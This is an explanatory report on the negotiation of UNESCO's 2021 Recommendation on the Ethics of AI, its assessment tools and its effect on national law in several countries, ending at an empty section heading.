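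### Privacy remains a right, with looser safeguards

Some governments wanted to limit the text to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. UNESCO's rapporteur describes a compromise in which privacy remained a right, but access to information and being informed about algorithmic processing did not.

The United Kingdom and Singapore asked to have it recorded that they would have preferred the privacy wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That wording protects people from "arbitrary interference with his privacy, family, home or correspondence", which mainly limits what others may do to them. Under paragraph 32, privacy must also be "protected and promoted", so it is not enough for a government to refrain from reading its citizens' messages.

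The adopted text omits the experts' phrase about collective privacy, and the rapporteur gave no reason. The phrase mattered because data can harm a group without identifying any of its members. For example, if a phone company sold a map showing that people from one village often visit a clinic for infectious diseases, an employer could turn away everyone from that village, though the map names nobody. Part of the idea remains in paragraph 47, where the states added respect for Indigenous Peoples' self-governance of their data.

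Governments softened several safeguards. The experts wanted privacy impact assessments to be "thorough", but the adopted text requires only "adequate" ones (34). "The highest level of data security" became an "appropriate level of data protection" (73). The experts' privacy principle included a right to have personal data erased. The adopted text mentions erasure only in the policy area on data, as an "ability" with an exception for "certain circumstances".

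Other changes help individuals. The states restored informed consent, which the experts had mentioned in May but dropped from the principle in September (33). They named surveillance as a concern for privacy law (72) and added the rule against misusing pupils' data (104). In the September draft, oversight of data was to respect "data sovereignty", but in the adopted paragraph 73 it "keeps individuals in control of their personal data". But the states also strengthened the wording on state sovereignty in paragraph 46, from "should be respected" to "must be respected".

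The negotiations are also the reason nearly all personal data count as sensitive under paragraph 74. The experts' draft had a shorter list that included trade union membership and sexual life. The delegates replaced part of it with their new list of protected grounds. This made age, gender and language sensitive and removed trade union membership and sexual life.

### A weaker right to know and a better chance to object

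The September draft gave people the right to know when a decision was made "on the basis of AI algorithms" and let them "require or request" an explanation. Paragraph 38 of the adopted text gives them only "the opportunity to request" one. However, it also covers decisions that an algorithm merely informed. It adds access to the reasons for a decision and to a staff member who can correct it, neither of which the experts had asked for.

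The adopted version is better for a family whose child has lost a school place, because it gives them more than the knowledge that software was involved. But it leaves campaigners and judges unable to cite the Recommendation as evidence that 193 governments recognise a right to know about algorithmic decisions.

The states made the same exchange in paragraph 127. They removed users' "right" to identify easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine, though states should still ensure that users can do so. They also added the option of refusing the machine and asking for a person. After the adoption, AlgorithmWatch praised "the rights assigned to those affected by AI systems", although the delegates had avoided the word "right".

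On explainability, the experts wrote that outcomes "should be understandable", and the states changed this to "should aim to be understandable". They also added a commitment to explainable algorithms and a duty to explain decisions with lasting effects (40). The softer wording is more realistic for large neural networks, which are hard to explain, and the duty to explain is more useful to the person affected than the stronger wording was. Under the adopted text, ethical impact assessments should still be open to the public, but only "where appropriate" (53).

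The experts had already changed their minds about code and datasets by September 2020, so the governments only had to decide whether to keep the clause. Singapore objected that the clause didn't specify who should receive the code, and that such a general requirement might infringe privacy and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. The delegates kept it anyway. Singapore's objection was reasonable, and adding a few words to limit the recipients to courts and independent auditors would have met most of it.

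Iran argued that states, as well as people, should be informed of algorithmic decisions because states are responsible for national security. The adopted text does not include this proposal, which would have turned a protection for individuals into a source of information for governments. The delegates kept protection for whistle-blowers (43), which the September draft had lacked, although Russia and Iran objected that the concept did not exist in their legislation and that the provision would be meaningless there.

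### Sexual orientation leaves the list, and race joins it

The list of protected grounds caused a long dispute. Delegates formed a working group on it in April, but the full meeting did not approve the group's list. During the extra consultations, delegates approved the same list for paragraphs 28 and 74, then copied it into paragraphs 13 and 19.

The rapporteur did not report which countries opposed the experts' list or what they argued. She recorded that Russia was uncomfortable with the term "gender diversity" in paragraph 92 and proposed replacing it with "gender equality" or adding "boys and men". The other countries kept the original wording, and Russia had its concern noted. This does not show that Russia was behind the deletion of sexual orientation. In paragraph 90, on violence against women, governments also replaced the experts' reference to "all other types of gender identities"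 with "under-represented groups".

The governments improved the list in some respects by adding race, colour and descent. Neither of the experts' lists had included race or colour, which is strange for a text about biased algorithms. Besides sexual orientation and gender identity, the governments removed sex, property and indigenous origin, but they kept gender and ethnic origin.

"Any other grounds" is a poor substitute for naming sexual orientation and gender identity. A government that wants to exclude them can point out that the drafters included them and the states removed them. The experts' closing phrase, "other status", would have been safer, because the UN committee read those words in 2009 to cover both.

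In paragraph 29, governments changed "all efforts" to "all reasonable efforts". This is less of a retreat than it looks, because a regulator can judge whether an effort was reasonable, whereas "all efforts", taken literally, would never let a developer stop testing. The states also broadened the paragraph by replacing the experts' phrase "inappropriate socio-technical biases based on identity prejudice" with "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes", which also covers indirect discrimination by an employer with no prejudice.

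Governments weakened their obligations in paragraph 28. In the draft they were "obliged to demonstrate equity" between urban and rural areas and among all persons, but in the adopted text they "should promote" it. The richest countries' "obligation of solidarity" became a "responsibility".

### A stricter test for using AI

Paragraph 26, on when to use AI, became stricter at each stage. The May 2020 draft said an AI method should not have an "excessive negative infringement" on the text's values, which implied that some infringement was acceptable. In September the experts deleted "excessive" and added the requirement of rigorous scientific foundations. The states then extended the test to the choice to use AI at all, and added that its use "must not violate or abuse human rights". They also extended the rule that a human should have the final say beyond life-and-death decisions to those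 that are hard to reverse.

The sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance was added last. The rapporteur did not record who proposed it, and no country asked her to note an objection. Governments that practise mass surveillance may have seen little reason to oppose such a loosely worded sentence, but nothing on record confirms this.

### Ethics and human rights law

The delegates also argued about whether ethics may supplement human rights law. According to the September preamble, ethical values could offer guidance "where the ambit of norms is unclear" or where no norms existed yet. Some governments worried that ethics would displace human rights law and proposed amendments to this passage, but many others replied that the amendments would completely change its meaning. The chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended to replace the law.

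The adopted preamble states that ethical values "can help develop and implement" rights-based policies and legal norms, and it does not mention gaps. The states also deleted a sentence from paragraph 1 in which the experts had refused to equate ethics with law or human rights.

The change to paragraph 11 matters more than either of these. The experts described "inevitable trade-offs" among the principles, to be settled in context. The states wrote instead that there "may be tensions" and added the strict test for any limitation of human rights. Without this test, a ministry could have treated privacy as one consideration to weigh against convenience.

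The states also changed paragraph 65, on respect for local customs and religious traditions, by adding "due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". In June, Iran and Russia tried to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to remove the reference to customs and traditions, but both stayed.

### What Russia and Iran obtained

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the negotiation as a contest between a "sovereignist approach", defended by Russia, Iran and others, and a multilateral one, promoted by predominantly Western countries. The rapporteur's report partly supports this. Iran appears in ten of its 37 numbered paragraphs and Russia in nine, usually because they wanted less outside involvement or more deference to national law. But the rapporteur mostly named countries that asked her to record their position,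 so quieter opponents do not appear. Some of the recorded positions also don't fit the pattern. Russia worried that speakers of minority languages would lose out because paragraph 106 mentioned only local and indigenous languages, and the two countries that objected to the privacy wording were the UK and Singapore.

Russia's clearest success was the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Its opponents then cited the text's voluntary nature to resist further weakening. In the last discussion, on the responsibilities of businesses, most delegates did not want to weaken the wording much because the text was non-binding and now expressly voluntary. Clause 3 still became milder. States no longer have to "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies, but only to ensure that companies "play their respective roles". When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph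 on open data, a large majority refused because a non-binding text could not override national law anyway.

Russia also thought the text overemphasised evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. The others disagreed, but they had already limited UNESCO's help with readiness and ethical impact assessments to "interested" member states. The June text also lacks the "comparative index" of national AI ethics policies that the experts had suggested UNESCO publish. This is a considerable loss because the text has no penalties, and an index would have let journalists and voters compare their government with its neighbours.

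Iran wanted protection against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions that states impose on their own. It argued that these hinder cooperation on AI. Most delegates thought this fell outside UNESCO's mandate, and as a compromise they added "including through multilateralism" to the preamble. Iran's requests for references to the UN Charter and the right to development were more successful.

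### Global Partners Digital's verdict

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights in digital policy, commented on the 2020 draft and two later ones. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, which GPD published on 30 April 2021, criticised the draft for taking an ethical approach instead of one based on human rights. It argued that states wanting to escape their human rights obligations could use ethics as a weaker alternative. It also complained that the draft contained around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority, so impact assessments and human oversight were hard to find among advice on museums and training for artists.

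GPD was more positive in its second article under that title (2021), published on 3 August. It found the final text more clearly grounded in human rights law, with ethics mostly as a supplement. It also welcomed the sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance, which it listed among the changes to the final text, so the delegates probably added it during the 2021 sessions. GPD still objected to undefined terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies, and to the limited role of human decision-makers. It warned that UNESCO's ethical impact assessment might distract from assessments based purely on human rights.

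GPD is right that the adopted text gives human rights law greater weight, and paragraph 11 is the best evidence. Its criticism of the text on human oversight is only partly fair. GPD wanted humans to make the decision wherever AI may have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights, and it quoted the sentence in paragraph 36 about life and death. Paragraph 26 already goes further, because it also covers decisions that are hard to reverse. GPD's example in April was a criminal sentence, and a prison term is hard to reverse, so a judge should have the final say under the adopted wording. A refused visa or a fine that the authorities can later refund might still fall outside the rule.

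GPD did not comment in August on the deletion of sexual orientation and gender identity, or on the loss of the right to know about algorithmic decisions. The procedures in paragraph 38 make up for much of the lost right, so that loss is mostly one of status, but nothing comparable makes up for the deletion.

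## How is it meant to guide national law?

The Recommendation creates no rights that people can enforce in court, so its effect on them depends largely on national law. UNESCO's member states agreed to change their laws where necessary, to have public authorities study the effects of AI systems, and to make clear who is liable when a system causes harm. UNESCO wrote two questionnaires to help. Governments use the readiness assessment to look for gaps in their laws and institutions. Officials use the ethical impact assessment to examine a particular AI system, ideally before they buy it.

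Both tools are voluntary, and UNESCO can't penalise a government that ignores them.

### From principle to statute

Paragraph 8(a) describes the Recommendation as a framework to guide states "in the formulation of their legislation, policies or other instruments". Paragraph 9 calls for new law only where necessary, so a country whose data protection act already covers AI systems may need only guidance from its regulator. Under the firmer wording of paragraph 61, any new law "must comply" with the state's human rights obligations. A parliament therefore can't make mass face scanning acceptable just by passing a law that permits it.

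The Recommendation's practical steps are spread across about twenty paragraphs. The table applies them to an invented case in which a health ministry wants rules for software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first.

| Step | Paragraphs | What it would mean for the hospital software |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use AI at all | 57 | The hospital compares the software with hiring another triage nurse |
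| Assess the effects | 50, 53 | The hospital studies the risks to patients, and outsiders review the study |
| Test before release | 51 | The developer tries the software in working hospitals, if needed |
| Keep monitoring | 52, 53 | The hospital tracks errors for as long as it uses the software |
| Settle liability | 68 | The law specifies who compensates a patient whom the software ranked too low |
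| Try out the rules | 69 | A few hospitals follow the draft law before parliament votes on it |

Paragraph 57 is the most demanding of these. It covers existing as well as proposed systems, and a public authority that finds a violation of human rights obligations should prohibit the system's use. But authorities assess themselves, and a ministry that has spent millions on a system has a strong incentive not to find a violation. Paragraph 62 helps a little by recommending that independent bodies monitor the social and economic impact of AI that states buy for sensitive fields such as policing, welfare, health care and the courts.

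Under paragraph 68, states should introduce new liability rules or clarify how existing ones apply. The paragraph also states that responsibility must always lie with people or legal entities and that AI systems should not have legal personality. If the triage software were a legal person, the hospital could tell an injured patient to sue the software, which has no assets to pay damages. The states did not settle whether the patient has to prove that somebody was careless, or how the hospital and the developer should share the cost.

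A regulatory sandbox normally lets a company try a new product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. In paragraph 69, the states also wanted to test laws this way before adopting them. Two hospitals might discover, for example, that a duty to explain every ranking takes a nurse ten minutes per patient. Such a trial is good for finding rules that don't work, but less good for predicting how companies will behave once they have to obey, because those that volunteer are probably the most cooperative.

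### The readiness assessment

Paragraph 49 commits UNESCO to developing a method for "interested" states to find out how prepared they are. The result is UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which its staff wrote with a group of more than 20 experts. It has five parts, which UNESCO calls dimensions:

- **Legal and regulatory:** AI strategy and rules, data protection, data sharing, public purchasing, freedom of information and redress.
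- **Social and cultural:** gaps in internet use, diversity, public trust, the environment, health and heritage.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, publications on AI ethics, and teaching.
- **Economic:** jobs, investment and the size of the technology sector.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** electricity, internet connections, data centres and official statistics.

Some answers are figures from public databases, and others are written descriptions with links to the relevant laws. The indicators vary widely and include the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per head, meaning top-ranked competitors on a website for data science contests. UNESCO is evidently measuring a country's ability to build AI as well as its ability to control it, and a government could improve a great deal on the first while doing nothing about the second.

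The first question on data protection is whether the country has a data protection law or is preparing one. Eleven more follow, including whether people can delete their data, when the law requires consent or a privacy impact assessment, whether it limits collection to necessary data, and whether victims of a violation can get compensation. These questions closely match paragraph 73 of the Recommendation, but they omit the important point of whether the data protection body is independent. They cover only whether one exists and what its mandate is.

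A country without a personal data law can use the same questions to decide what to put in one. Cambodia's law was still in preparation, according to a summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) in the OECD's policy database.

Discrimination law gets much less attention. It appears once, as an example in a question for countries without a national AI strategy. A country with one could complete the questionnaire without mentioning whether its equality law covers indirect discrimination or applies to software. The questions on equality are mostly about access and staffing, such as how many women use the internet, whether technology companies must publish diversity statistics, and whether enough text exists online to train AI systems in Indigenous languages. These questions are reasonable, but none would reveal that a bank's software wrongly refuses more women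 than men. The nearest question is about redress for harm caused by AI systems, with a useful follow-up on whether regulators and courts can obtain information about how a system works.

UNESCO encourages the people who fill in the questionnaire to go beyond it, so a careful team could add an account of equality law. An independent consultant or research organisation does the work, with help from a national team of officials, academics, companies, civil society groups and UNESCO staff. UNESCO first seeks high-level political support so that ministries will cooperate. The team then receives training, collects the answers and presents a draft report at a workshop for a wider group.

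The arrangement is more independent than a government's report on itself, but the government is still involved. In El Salvador, UNESCO prepared the report with the government's National Artificial Intelligence Agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Such an agency knows the facts but has an interest in a favourable account of them.

The final country report describes the state of each dimension and the work already under way, and ends with a roadmap of institutions and rules to create or strengthen. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), for example, is 57 pages long and opens with an overview based on the questionnaire. UNESCO publishes the reports online, and a country can repeat the exercise later to measure its progress. The experts had suggested an index of national policies in 2020, but UNESCO does not rank countries and says only that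 comparisons on particular topics "might be envisaged".

### From one question to a reform in Chile

One of the legal questions is whether the country has a national framework for data sharing. In a paper for a United Nations commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that Chile's ministries coordinated poorly on data quality and management, so public agencies could not share information quickly and securely. UNESCO linked this to Chile's lack of policies on AI and the environment and its limited knowledge of how technology affected children, women and sexual minorities.

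UNESCO concluded that a country needs one coherent framework across all sectors, with secure data sharing, checks on data quality and ethical safeguards. After the assessment, Chile's digital government office worked on a technical standard for publishing official datasets and a strategy for managing public data. Chile also passed a cybersecurity law that created a national agency to oversee public and private institutions.

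The standard and the strategy directly address the original question. The cybersecurity law does so less directly, since it makes sharing safer but doesn't require ministries to share anything with each other. All of these reforms may also have had other causes. Better sharing can also weaken privacy, because once the health ministry and the tax office can exchange records easily, someone will want to combine them. A government that follows this part of its roadmap therefore also needs strong data protection law.

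### The ethical impact assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is used to assess a single AI system. UNESCO wrote it mainly for officials who buy such systems, because purchasing is one of the main ways AI reaches sensitive public services. Developers can use it too.

The assessment has two parts. In the first, the project team describes the system, justifies the use of AI, names the people responsible and plans how to consult those affected. The team should continue only if the use of AI is proportionate to the aim and the Recommendation doesn't prohibit the project. The second part has seven sections based on the Recommendation's principles. In each, the team answers questions about safeguards and then lists the system's likely good and bad effects.

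Suppose a city's housing office wants software to rank applicants for social housing. In the first part, the team has to consider whether caseworkers with a simple points list would do as well, and whether anyone could adapt the software for social scoring. In the second, it might note that the software could rank disabled applicants too low. It would then rate the harm on four scales:

- **Gravity**, from moderate to catastrophic. A lasting loss of dignity counts as "critical" and a temporary one as "serious".
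- **Scope**, meaning who suffers the harm and for how long.
- **Remediability**, from very low to high. If a family's health has worsened in a damp flat, the rating is probably "low".
- **Likelihood**, from low to very high.

The team also has to describe how it will reduce the harm and when it would switch the software off immediately. But it doesn't combine the ratings into a total, and it doesn't have to cancel the purchase, whatever the ratings are. UNESCO wants teams to start before the purchase, use the answers when choosing a supplier and review them regularly once the system is running.

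The questions on privacy, fairness and transparency are the most detailed ones relevant here:

| Subject | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Which personal data can the system use, and for how long will the office keep them? Does it link databases? Do people actively consent? Can they have their data deleted? |
| Fairness | Did the team test the system on different groups, and on people who belong to several of them? Did accuracy differ? Which technical definition of fairness does the system follow? |
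| Transparency | Do people know that AI informed the decision? Who can review a complaint and correct the result, and how quickly? Can public authorities get a copy of the code? |

The question about the definition of fairness partly fills a gap in the Recommendation, because a supplier now has to choose a definition and name it. But the supplier doesn't have to justify the choice or report results on the other measures, so the developer of COMPAS could have named the definition on which its score did well. A city could fix this by adding one line to the form.

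The list of characteristics the team uses to consider its own diversity includes sexual orientation, which governments had deleted from the Recommendation. The team uses the governments' own list, which omits sexual orientation, to test the system for discrimination, though UNESCO adds that teams should consider other characteristics too.

The questions on transparency go a little further than paragraph 38. The team has to give a time limit for dealing with complaints, but UNESCO doesn't suggest what would be reasonable, so a housing office could enter eighteen months and still complete the form correctly.

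An office buying software often knows little about how the software works, so UNESCO suggests that it answer what it can, such as the purpose of the project, and send the other questions to the companies bidding for the contract. The answers can then help decide who wins, which gives bidders a strong reason to make their software look fair. The best protection is to write the answers into the contract, as UNESCO recommends for ethical requirements in general. A false statement about testing would then be a breach of contract, and a court can enforce the contract even though the Recommendation is soft law. UNESCO encourages offices to publish the completed form but doesn't require it.

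### Could an ethical assessment displace a human rights assessment?

Global Partners Digital warned in 2021 that UNESCO's ethical assessment might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. A human rights impact assessment identifies the rights a project may affect, such as privacy or a fair trial, and checks each against the law. An ethical assessment also covers matters that are not rights, such as carbon emissions or public understanding of AI.

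The finished tool partly supports the worry. Its rating scales come from human rights assessments, but UNESCO considered the existing methods "often highly granular and oversized" and shortened them. Only one question is directly about whether the system could affect fundamental rights, and answering "yes" doesn't lead to any further step. The tool quotes the Recommendation's rule that any limitation of rights needs a lawful basis, but the team never has to name the law that permits the system. Our housing office could fill in every box without a lawyer noticing that it had no power to collect applicants' medical records.

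Another risk is that when good effects are listed in the same form as harms, shorter waiting times for thousands of applicants look like a fair exchange for a few wrongful refusals. Human rights law doesn't allow a public authority to excuse a violation because the system benefits other people, and under paragraph 57 the authority should prohibit the system's use.

UNESCO defends the tool by saying that it builds on other assessments and isn't meant to replace them, and that each country has to adapt it to its own rules. The Recommendation supports this. Paragraph 50 calls for impact assessments "such as" an ethical one, so a state can choose a human rights assessment instead, as the EU has done for some systems. Paragraph 52 makes human rights obligations part of any ethical assessment.

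The two assessments can coexist in principle, but a small office with time for only one form will complete the ethical one, because it is free, ready to use and has UNESCO's name on it. The simplest solution is to require a full human rights assessment whenever an office answers "yes" to the question about fundamental rights. Systems that predict burst water pipes would then need only the short form, while those that allocate homes would also need a proper legal check.

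### Monitoring, reporting and help from UNESCO

Under paragraph 131, states should "credibly and transparently" monitor their own policies on AI ethics, according to their conditions and constitutions. Under paragraph 132, they should involve vulnerable people in this. Paragraph 133 calls for indicators and targets, continuous checks in proportion to the risks, and tracer studies, which follow the same people over time. Paragraph 134 lists options that states "may wish to consider", including an ethics commission and an observatory.

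Paragraph 133 contains the most valuable idea here, because it covers the impact of AI systems on individuals and society. The readiness assessment mostly records laws, institutions and resources. It includes a good question after nearly every law, on whether anyone has assessed how well the law works, but a government can answer "no" and go on to the next question. To learn whether fewer people are wrongly refused housing, a country would have to collect the evidence itself.

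UNESCO's constitution requires states to report to UNESCO even if they have never done a readiness assessment, which is voluntary. *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a UNESCO paper from the drafting stage, describes these reports as generally due every four years. States face no penalty for a late or empty report.

UNESCO offers several kinds of help:

- AI Ethics Experts Without Borders is a network of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, who advise governments on policy and legislation.
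- The Global Observatory publishes country reports and examples of good practice, and an annual forum brings governments together.
- A project with the European Commission and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority trains the bodies that supervise AI.

Judges need help too, because they will have to decide whether an explanation or a set of error rates is good enough. Under paragraph 63, states should strengthen judges' ability to rule on AI and protect judicial independence when courts use AI. UNESCO opened a free online course on AI and the rule of law for judges and court staff in 2022.

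By late 2025 the readiness assessment was under way or complete in more than 70 countries. Much of the money for the assessments comes from outside donors, and UNESCO names the Patrick McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission. Donors and budgets therefore influence which countries get help first, and in some regions one consultant may have to cover several countries.

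### Should the text have been binding?

The main argument for a voluntary text is that it reaches governments that would probably never have ratified a treaty against mass surveillance. But by UNESCO's count, little more than half of the member states took part in the 2021 talks, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Even so, hardly any other text on AI has the support of so many governments.

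The other advantage is flexibility. One country may prefer a detailed statute on liability, while another leaves its courts to extend existing law case by case, and both can follow paragraph 68. UNESCO argues that governments can't regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation, so they need tools that work alongside the law. The text's voluntary status also helped delegates resist weaker wording during the negotiations, and a binding text might have been considerably vaguer.

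The argument against the Recommendation is that nobody can make a government comply, since there is no court, complaints procedure or fine. UNESCO (2023) claimed that the Recommendation "clearly signals the end" of self-regulation in AI. That is true as a statement of intent about companies, and paragraph 55 calls for "strong enforcement mechanisms" against the harm their systems cause. But the states still regulate themselves, which they criticise companies for doing. They decide which provisions to apply, assess their own systems and report on their own progress.

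A treaty would not necessarily solve this. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, still depends on governments' willingness to join. States also break treaties. Several governments that use AI for mass surveillance have long been bound by human rights law that forbids it.

The voluntary approach suits a government that has no data protection law because it lacks lawyers, money or experience. Such a government can benefit from a questionnaire, a roadmap and a visiting expert, and a fine would not help it. The approach has very little to offer people whose government has the lawyers but chooses to spy on its critics. A workshop won't change that government's mind, and its citizens would need a court that it can't ignore.

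## Has it changed law or practice so far?

The Recommendation has prompted a lot of activity and has probably influenced some national policies. There is much less evidence that it has changed laws. In Chile, Kenya, India and Senegal, governments passed their main data protection law, or began the work that led to it, before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The UN Human Rights Council cited the Recommendation in October 2026, but alongside many other texts, some older.

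### What the uptake figures count

UNESCO reported working with 60 countries in 2024, but its annual review described that work in two ways. In the preface, Azoulay wrote that UNESCO was helping 60 states to integrate the Recommendation's principles "into national legislation and policies". On a page of statistics, UNESCO described the 60 countries as working with it "to assess and enhance" their AI policies. The second description is more modest and probably more accurate, since a country can assess its policies without changing them.

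UNESCO reported in both June and November 2025 that more than 70 countries had begun or finished the readiness assessment, but it did not say how many had finished.

Three donors paid for most of the assessments. UNESCO's paper for the UN commission on science and technology lists the countries each donor covered. Assuming no country appears twice, the Patrick McGovern Foundation paid for 15, Japan paid for 24, and the European Commission's project covers 18. That makes 57, or about four-fifths of the 70. The count therefore partly reflects how much money UNESCO has raised. A government that accepts a free assessment has shown some interest, but less than one that pays for its own.

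The findings UNESCO published in that paper are mostly about skills and infrastructure. In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with a world average of about 44%. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its national income on research and needed nine million more technology workers by 2030. The paper was about science and innovation, so these examples suit its subject, and the full country reports cover more. Still, a government could act on all of these findings without protecting anyone's data or correcting a biased decision.

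Member states' own reports to UNESCO are unlikely to settle whether the Recommendation has changed law or practice, because UNESCO has no power to inspect. The reports can be reliable on whether a law exists, which anyone can check, but they are much less reliable on whether officials obey it.

### Four countries and their data protection laws

None of these four countries started work on a data protection law after November 2021, which would be the clearest sign that the Recommendation had changed national privacy law.

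| Country | Main data protection law | When the work began |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | Law of 2024, replacing most of a weak one from 1999 | Government bill of 2017 |
| Kenya | Act of 2019 | Before the Recommendation |
| India | Act of 2023, with rules in 2025 | Supreme Court ruling of 2017 |
| Senegal | Law of 2008 | Before the Recommendation |

**Chile** provides the strongest evidence of UNESCO's influence. It was among the first countries to complete the assessment, which criticised the sharing of data between ministries. In May 2024 the government published a revised national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI. UNESCO said that both followed its recommendations.

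That claim is more convincing for the policy than for the bill. Chile published the original policy in October 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, so the assessment is a plausible reason for revising it less than three years later. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, with a prohibited category at the top, as the EU's AI Act does and the Recommendation does not. Chile's legislators probably took the bill's structure from the AI Act and its general aims from several sources.

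The new data protection law matters more to individuals. It creates an agency to enforce people's rights, which the 1999 law did not, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. But the government had proposed the reform in 2017 and Congress had debated it for years, so UNESCO's assessment can't have started it, though it may have helped to get it passed.

**Kenya** already had much of what paragraph 73 of the Recommendation asks for. Its 2019 act created a data protection commissioner and gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. The figures UNESCO published from the Kenyan assessment are about access to AI's benefits, which paragraph 28 treats as part of fairness. Only 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, against 44% in towns, and the country's nine data centres were mainly in Nairobi. The figures don't show whether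 lenders or employers use software that discriminates.

Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025. Citizens cannot rely on a strategy in court, so it does not count as a change in law or practice until a law or a budget follows.

**India** reached similar results by another route. In 2017 its Supreme Court ruled that privacy was a fundamental right. A government committee then drafted a data protection bill, and after several versions Parliament passed the act in August 2023. UNESCO and the Indian IT ministry began consultations for the readiness assessment only in 2024. In November 2025 the government issued AI governance guidelines with seven principles, including fairness and equity. It credited the principles to a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, though the committee's members may have known the Recommendation, as most people who work on AI policy do.

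In **Senegal**, UNESCO reported that farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in the countryside and in local languages. This is an unusually clear example of discrimination through unrepresentative data, because a farmer who follows bad planting advice can lose a harvest. Fewer than 30% of Senegal's science and engineering students were women, which UNESCO thought narrowed the questions researchers asked.

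The remedy is also less obvious than in the other cases. Senegal's data protection law limits what organisations may do with personal data, but it doesn't oblige anyone to collect soil records in Wolof-speaking villages, and that work would need funding. Senegal published an AI strategy in 2023, the same year that UNESCO released its questionnaire, so the dates don't show which influenced the other.

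### Telling influence from coincidence

Dates can rule out influence, as they do for the start of Chile's data protection reform, but they can't establish it, because a law passed after an assessment may have had many other causes. The most important of these is the EU's 2016 data protection regulation, since companies that want to receive personal data from Europe have an interest in similar laws at home.

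An official text that credits UNESCO is better evidence of influence, but still weak, because governments thank international organisations out of courtesy, especially those that paid for a workshop. The absence of credit also proves little, since a civil servant may take an idea from a UNESCO report without citing it.

Almost every text on AI ethics calls for privacy, transparency and fairness, so a national strategy that does the same could have drawn on any of them. The Recommendation's less common provisions are better signs of its influence. Far fewer texts call on governments to include a gender action plan in their digital policies (paragraph 88), or to let users refuse a machine that imitates a living being and ask for a person (paragraph 127). A law containing both provisions would be good evidence that its drafters had consulted the Recommendation.

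The best evidence would come from comparing countries that were funded earlier with those funded later. Comparing countries that did the assessment with those that didn't would exaggerate UNESCO's effect, because governments that volunteer are already more interested in regulating AI. The McGovern Foundation funded 15 countries, all of them willing, in three rounds. If the four in the first round changed their laws sooner than the six in the last, UNESCO's help would be a likely reason. If all 15 changed their laws at about the same time, after the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, the Act would be a better explanation. Fifteen countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and UNESCO may have started with the most interested, but this comparison would still be much more informative than a total of 70.

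None of this measures changes in practice. To do so, a researcher would have to find out whether a refused applicant in Santiago or Nairobi now receives reasons she wouldn't have received in 2021.

### What companies disclose

UNESCO has also approached companies directly. At its 2024 forum in Slovenia, eight organisations, including Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo and Salesforce, signed an agreement to apply the Recommendation's values and principles when they develop and use AI. Journalists can cite this public commitment, but no outside body can enforce it. Large companies also had their own AI principles before 2024, and some were already preparing for the EU's AI Act, so it is as hard to separate the Recommendation's influence from coincidence for companies as it is for states.

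The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, works with UNESCO on a survey, the AI Company Data Initiative. The survey uses questions based on the Recommendation to collect what companies disclose about how they govern AI. This is a sensible way to study thousands of firms, since nobody could inspect them all.

Company disclosures don't always reflect practice, though. A company may report that it assesses risks to human rights without publishing any assessments. It may describe its training data as "publicly available text", which is accurate for the Enron emails but doesn't tell the senders that their messages were used. It may advertise a complaints process handled by staff who can't change decisions, which falls short of paragraph 38. A careful company may also publish little and so look worse than it is. The survey is best at showing which subjects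 companies avoid, and a regulator has reason to question a company that discloses nothing about users' rights.

### A binding treaty with similar aims

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is separate from the European Union, which took part in the negotiations along with 11 states from outside the Council, including the United States, Japan and Mexico.

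The convention shares much with the Recommendation. States that join must adopt or maintain measures on privacy, equality, transparency and accountability for AI systems. They must also provide remedies for human rights violations and make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human. Unlike the Recommendation, the convention is legally binding on states that join it.

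The convention is narrower than the Recommendation. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with the risks from other private companies. States don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which is where mass surveillance usually takes place. The preamble condemns unlawful surveillance, but no article is as plain as the sentence in paragraph 26 of the Recommendation.

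Ten parties signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. Signatories must still ratify it, which usually takes a vote in parliament. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. A year after it opened for signature, none of the first ten had ratified it. For a state that has signed but not ratified it, the convention has little more practical force than the Recommendation.

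The Council of Europe's AI convention is difficult to trace to UNESCO. The Council set up a committee on AI in 2019 that finished its study of a possible treaty in December 2020, when UNESCO's text was still a draft. The convention's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD. The two texts resemble each other mostly because both draw on the same human rights treaties and many of the same governments negotiated them.

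### Resolution 63/15

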